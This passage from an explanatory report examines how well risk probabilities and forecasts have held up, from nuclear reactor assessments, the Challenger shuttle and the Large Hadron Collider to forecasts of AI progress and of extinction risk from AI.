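| WASH-1400 | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years |
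| Recent assessments of US plants | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Westinghouse's estimate for its AP1000 reactor | 1 in 2 million |
| Indian operator's estimate for the Kudankulam reactors | 1 in 10 million |
| US record (one accident) | 1 in 3,840 |
| World record (eight reactors) | 1 in 1,906 |

Reactors around the world have suffered core damage about ten times as often as WASH-1400 estimated for American ones. But the American record alone does not refute that estimate. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as WASH-1400 estimated, the chance of at least one such accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%. Siu and colleagues calculate that the American record is compatible with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

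The manufacturers' and operators' figures are much harder to defend. If 1 in 10 million were typical, the expected number of damaged cores worldwide by 2012 would have been 0.0015, but there were eight. Raju concludes that the record rules out such figures even if safety has improved exponentially, or if the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 are counted as one accident.

Siu and colleagues object that worldwide averages treat all reactors as interchangeable, although designs and sites differ and operators have made many changes after accidents. This is a good reason not to apply the figure of 1 in 1,906 to a particular American plant. But the AP1000 would have to be about 1,000 times safer than the average reactor in the record to match Westinghouse's estimate, and the Kudankulam reactors about 5,000 times safer.

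Fukushima shows how such small numbers can arise. The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju points out that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Defenders of the method value it more for comparing risks than for estimating the total. Engineers can use the same model to calculate a plant's risk before and after a proposed change, and many of the model's errors will affect both results alike. WASH-1400 traced the largest part of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. The NRC (1995) reported that commercial reactor operators were using risk assessment to find their plants' vulnerabilities. From the mid-1990s to 2016, the estimated chance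 of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States fell from about 1% to 0.5% a year, partly because of changes to the plants and partly because of better models.

This defence is convincing for weaknesses already in the model, but some were added late. Analysts began to model fires in detail only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and American regulators studied accidents during shutdowns only after French analysts found that these could be as likely as accidents at full power.

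### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at around 1 in 100,000. He noted that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

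Neither *Challenger*'s engineers nor its managers had large statistical trials to draw on. The engineers relied on expert judgement, as risk analysts often must, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites them in reply to people who think AI risk is too poorly understood to assign probabilities to. But the engineers had worked on the shuttle's parts. Feynman thought that the managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability or sincerely believed in it. He wrote that sincere belief would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with the engineers, in a passage that Laboratorium (2003) reproduces.

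Managers also misread the evidence they had. *Challenger* was lost because an O-ring, a rubber seal, failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had repeatedly found eroded O-rings before, but NASA officials took it as a sign of safety that the seals had held, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*.

The shuttle's earlier successes were weak evidence too. Even if the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight was right, the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. The 25th was lost. One loss in 25 flights is nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, so even someone who had thought management ten times as likely to be right should then have favored the engineers' estimate.

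NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing two or more shuttles was about 39%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million. The two losses rule out management's figure but are too few to confirm the engineers', since they are compatible with any risk from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 20.

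### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists began joining DNA from different organisms and growing it in bacteria. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. A group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for a moratorium, and leading laboratories agreed to suspend some experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as "contentious and grueling".

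Participants in the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA disagreed about how dangerous particular experiments were, although few if any thought the work was free of risk. Nobody there calculated the probability of a disaster. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, proposed making containment an essential part of each experiment's design and matching it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They conceded that the first estimates would be difficult and intuitive.

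The scheme had four levels, from minimal to high risk. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more physical protection it needed, and scientists could add biological protection by using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They planned to start with strict standards and change them as they learned more. This was precautionary, because they restricted their work before anyone had shown that it did harm. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as researchers gained experience and the feared harms did not appear.

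The scientists did not need a probability because they mainly had to decide which experiments needed more protection than others. A biologist can judge that a tumour virus is more worrying than a harmless soil bacterium without knowing how likely either is to start an epidemic. Overly cautious decisions wasted money and time, but later rules could correct them.

Experience could justify relaxing the rules only gradually. If 1,000 experiments pass without an accident, the accident rate is probably below about 0.3%, provided someone would have noticed one. That figure applies only to experiments done with the same protection. If no dangerous organism has ever escaped, researchers will have learned little about what one would do outside the laboratory.

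The approach also depended on being able to contain the work, which is possible in a sealed laboratory but not on a farm growing modified crops. The scientists at Asilomar warned that serious problems might come later, when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published a probability of this happening, although the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

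Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take such a number at face value, because the argument behind it may be wrong. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument must be either sound or unsound, so P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*). The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

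P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then:

P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, the chance of disaster through a flaw in the argument, so replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would reduce the result by only about 0.1%. Once a reported probability is much smaller than that chance, lowering it further adds almost no reassurance. The correction hardly matters for a moderate probability such as 10%.

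One flawed argument in a thousand seems realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In hospitals, about 1–2% of administered drugs involve a dose error, even though such errors can be fatal. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

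The closest example is an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Before it opened, physicists calculated that its yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion. They relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars or the Moon. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the calculation, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the reasoning had overlooked how weak the Earth's survival is as evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed.

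Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original figure, so a flawed safety argument does not imply that the machine is dangerous. The hardest number in the formula to justify is P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Safety reports leave this number out, and the formula does not provide it. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it should be for the LHC. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would stay at about one in a billion.

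They answer that even a small remaining probability of disaster matters when the stakes are this high. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster, P(*X*), would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(*X*|not *A*), would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought the claim that it was this low needed its own defence.

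Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to bring disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

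The best way to reduce the risk from a flawed safety argument is to add independent ones. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took this approach in their 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate, and that any that did not should keep an electric charge that would let matter stop them. If both claims were wrong, they argued, the long lives of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could quickly consume the Earth. These arguments share some physics, so their flaws may not be fully independent.

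The Earth has survived years of LHC operation, but we would expect that whether the risk of destroying it was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about observers also applies here, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however high the risk was.

### Where the numbers earned trust

Nuclear risk assessors had good evidence about pumps and valves, because these work or fail many times in many plants. Siu and colleagues report that when the NRC checked the failure rates used in its assessments against operating records, the two were generally consistent. The calculated reliability of whole safety systems also agreed reasonably well with the record for four of the five types compared, and the fifth had too little data. Early experts had overestimated how often events that can start an accident would occur. A comparable risk model for AI would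 need similar failure records for its own parts.

Data on individual parts do not show how failures combine, which was the problem with the generators at Fukushima. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents, which happen often enough to show whether the model is badly wrong. They also suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

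Reviewers also need to be able to follow the calculations. Lewis and colleagues found it very difficult to trace any calculation through WASH-1400, and thought this had weakened the original peer review. After they reported, the NRC told its staff to send out copies of the study only with their report and a statement of its own attached.

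## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nuclear engineers waited decades for enough accidents to test their estimates, but many AI forecasts could be checked much sooner because they predicted test scores or revenues only one to three years ahead. Forecasters have been fairly accurate when they could extend an existing trend for about a year, but less accurate about when a trend would steepen and how society would react.

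### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future*, this raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political outcomes for years and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation.

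*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of 352 AI researchers, cites Tetlock's result as a reason to doubt that researchers can foresee progress in their own field. It also gives two reasons for optimism: long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, and a group's combined forecast is usually much better than that of a random member.

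IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, later ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one of its years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years of questions, whereas by luck alone only about 2% of them would have finished in the top 2% again. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.195 for the combined forecasts of regular forecasters and 0.146, a quarter lower, for those of superforecasters.

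These results came from short-term questions with clear answers. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, credits superforecasters only with accuracy "over short time horizons" in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that tournaments are a poor fit for questions about human extinction, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right. AI progress is an intermediate case, because forecasters can often check their answers within a few years but have few earlier technologies to compare AI with.

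### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants forecast short-run and long-run threats to humanity and had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

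By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
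| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But anyone who underestimated the general speed of AI progress would have been too low on all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Even well-calibrated forecasters give 25% to some events that happen, so the experts' record is not terrible, but the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad is harder to excuse.

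*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* suggests that forecasters expected modest test scores partly because they expected slow growth in the inputs to AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on training AI models to grow by 6–11% a year and experts expected 6–20%, while the research organisation Epoch AI estimated 34–91%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.4, and growth of 91% multiplies it by 7. Both groups also expected slower improvement in algorithms than Epoch did.

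The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply underrate new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

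Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individually, they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

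Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend. Taking a median can cancel errors in opposite directions, but most of this group shared an error about AI, which a median cannot remove.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that professional forecasters had also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in 2021. They did so again in his contest for 2023, when AI experts were even further off. The advantage that experts had on AI questions in the XPT therefore does not always hold.

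Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Six years after the survey of 352 researchers, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with events and judged them "just right" overall.

### One year ahead

In late 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would be by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

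| Measure | Latest value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
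| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Epoch also called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but it later corrected the actual result upwards from 66.3%, which left the forecast about 13 points too low. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

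This is a better record than the XPT's, but the task was easier. The forecasters predicted one year ahead instead of about three, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late already knew about much of the year's eventual progress.

The worst numerical error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. By the end of 2024 the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8 times.

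Forecasters also underestimated biological risk. OpenAI rated its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical, and the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. A model could earn the high rating either by devising a truly new threat, which many had argued was unlikely, or by giving enough help to someone with only basic training, which AI researchers call uplift. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the rating for models' autonomy would, and both rose. These forecasts show whether people could predict OpenAI's ratings, which is easier to check than whether they could predict harm.

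OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, so the forecasting question about that rating had no answer. A regulator who relies on forecasts of a company's own ratings would face the same problem whenever the company changed its categories.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, ranked third for accuracy. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue.

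### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people keep answering, the institute can see how their views change and, eventually, whose forecasts were right.

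The panel's first results continued the pattern of underestimating AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

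In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict METR's time horizon at the end of the year. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

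The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

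Respondents gave these years on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance on AGI by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people, but a headline of "AGI by 2050" overstates the experts' confidence.

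Small changes in a question can also affect forecasts more than any new evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), examines a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing the same definition differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

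The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey estimate, and forecasts from prediction markets and models of computing power have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement between methods strengthens the signal, but it may be weaker evidence than it looks because all the methods respond to the same news. Repeated revisions in one direction also suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly, since forecasters who can predict that their next revision will be towards an earlier date should make it now.

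### Mathematics in 2026

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) explains the puzzle). In September AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On October 6 OpenAI announced solutions to more than 100 other open problems. One was a result on the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Tim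 Santens had considered "complete science fiction", as he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, a median 30 years away would imply about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% over the first two years. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the forecast's error, though, because AI solved a great many open problems in 2026.

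Other forecasters did only somewhat better. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd, a LEAP panelist who expected faster progress than most of the panel, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

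Some people made the opposite mistake and predicted progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score on that question was 0.36, while a 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001. But AI solved one of the problems less than nine months after his deadline, so he had a much better idea of the timing than the typical researcher in the survey. Scores for a single deadline can hide this, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities at several dates.

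### The record of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. They included many numerical predictions so that they could check the scenario later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

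The average combines predictions that were too high with others that were too low. "AI 2027" predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. The revenue gap had widened by September 2026. According to Todd, the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year at that point, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

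The grade also depends on what counts as the prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a time-horizon graph that contained an error. Actual progress has been at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central version of the model they had meant to show.

For a while, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the decisive steps to come later than in their own scenario, "AI 2027". In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

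They now expect that AI will probably be able to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. If METR is right, this is strong evidence against the old model. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and it studied only one company. Lifland and colleagues partly addressed the problem by trying simpler methods, which extend recent trends in different ways. Most of these put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the new forecast doesn't depend entirely on repairing the old model, though most of the methods do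 depend on recent trends continuing.

### Trends and turning points

Todd compared AI forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and most were about capabilities or revenue, so his ranking of the groups may not hold for other subjects.

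He traces his errors to two causes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected scores by adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. If a score has doubled from 5% to 10% in six months, adding five points every six months gives 20% after another year, while doubling every six months gives 40%.

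Trend extrapolation works well only when the forecaster has picked the right trend. Revenue is easy to measure, and the AI Digest forecasters had earlier figures for it, but they still missed by half because growth accelerated. In the XPT, extending current trends worked well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. A regulator could reasonably use a trend to decide which tests it will need next year, if it also prepares for scores well above the trend.

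Forecasters seldom have a trend to extrapolate in politics and culture. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would lead to models that write notes to themselves as they reason and then to agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs, and neither happened as he had feared. "AI 2027" also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

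The AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern, and Epoch suggests that they had less good data on social effects than on benchmarks. One social forecast held up. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that there has been none. But a forecast of no change tends to be right every year until the change comes, and a labour ministry would most want to know when that will be.

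### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how accurately forecasters predict future events. Early in 2026, a superforecaster quoted in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from the forecasting company Good Judgment, said that closing the last of the gap with superforecasters would be "brutally hard for AI". By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably closed it.

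The newest results come from the forecasting site Metaculus, which compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points.

AI makes good forecasts cheap enough for a regulator to order hundreds of them. But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far AI's forecasting skill extends beyond ordinary questions. A regulator mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a major cyberattack is if it approves a model and how likely if it refuses. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that a 20% chance of an event doesn't show whether a given decision would change that chance. Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade, because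 if the regulator approves the model, nobody will find out what would have happened if it had refused.

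## Can a forecast of catastrophe be justified or tested?

Unlike a forecast of next year's test scores, a forecast of human extinction could never be confirmed, because nobody would be left to do it. There is also no comparable past event to learn from. These forecasts still matter in politics, because a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority for any government. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

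Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. The forecaster can count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a theory that both sides accept, or point to a good record on other questions. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it counts, but that is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has pointed out that forecasters could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

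To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so the comparisons may provide some evidence. The fate of animals that competed with humans is a reason to take the danger seriously, but nobody can use it to choose between a probability of 1% and one of 10%.

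An event without precedent can have a well-founded probability if a reliable theory connects it to smaller events that happen often. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, yet scientists can estimate the chance that one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to larger impacts that nobody has seen. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide.

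Human behaviour follows less reliable patterns. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose frequency falls steadily as the number of deaths rises. Extending this trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. An error of 0.5 in the trend's slope (on logarithmic axes) would therefore change the answer about 3,000-fold, and the slope varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period the data cover. AI has caused far fewer deaths from which to extrapolate, and the systems people fear most may have little in common with the ones that caused them.

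Forecasters who have no trend to extrapolate sometimes break an event into steps and multiply the probabilities. In 2015, Nate Silver did this to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which comes to 1.6%, and put the overall chance at 2%. He probably overlooked that a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages has a better chance in the later ones. Someone who multiplies the chances that engineers will fail to make an AI safe, fail to notice the problem and fail to stop the AI can make the same mistake.

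### What the tournament's participants believed

Forecasters without data or a theory have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. The table shows the probabilities that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave to human extinction from AI by 2100.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

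The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, but the middle half of the experts' estimates spans a factor of 48. A politician who quotes "the experts' 3%" leaves out most of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found speculation instead of quantitative models. For example, participants speculated that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

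The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". As titotal reports, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But even an effect half as large on a logarithmic scale would change an estimate almost 800-fold.

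The participants hardly changed one another's minds, although the institute paid them for persuading others. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence methodically, as Bayesians, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer expect events to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

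The two groups may also have failed to agree for more mundane reasons. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow written exchanges, and one said they usually waited more than a week for feedback. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to agree therefore doesn't prove that there was no evidence to agree on, but it leaves a regulator with two informed groups and no obvious way to choose between them.

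### Does a good record help?

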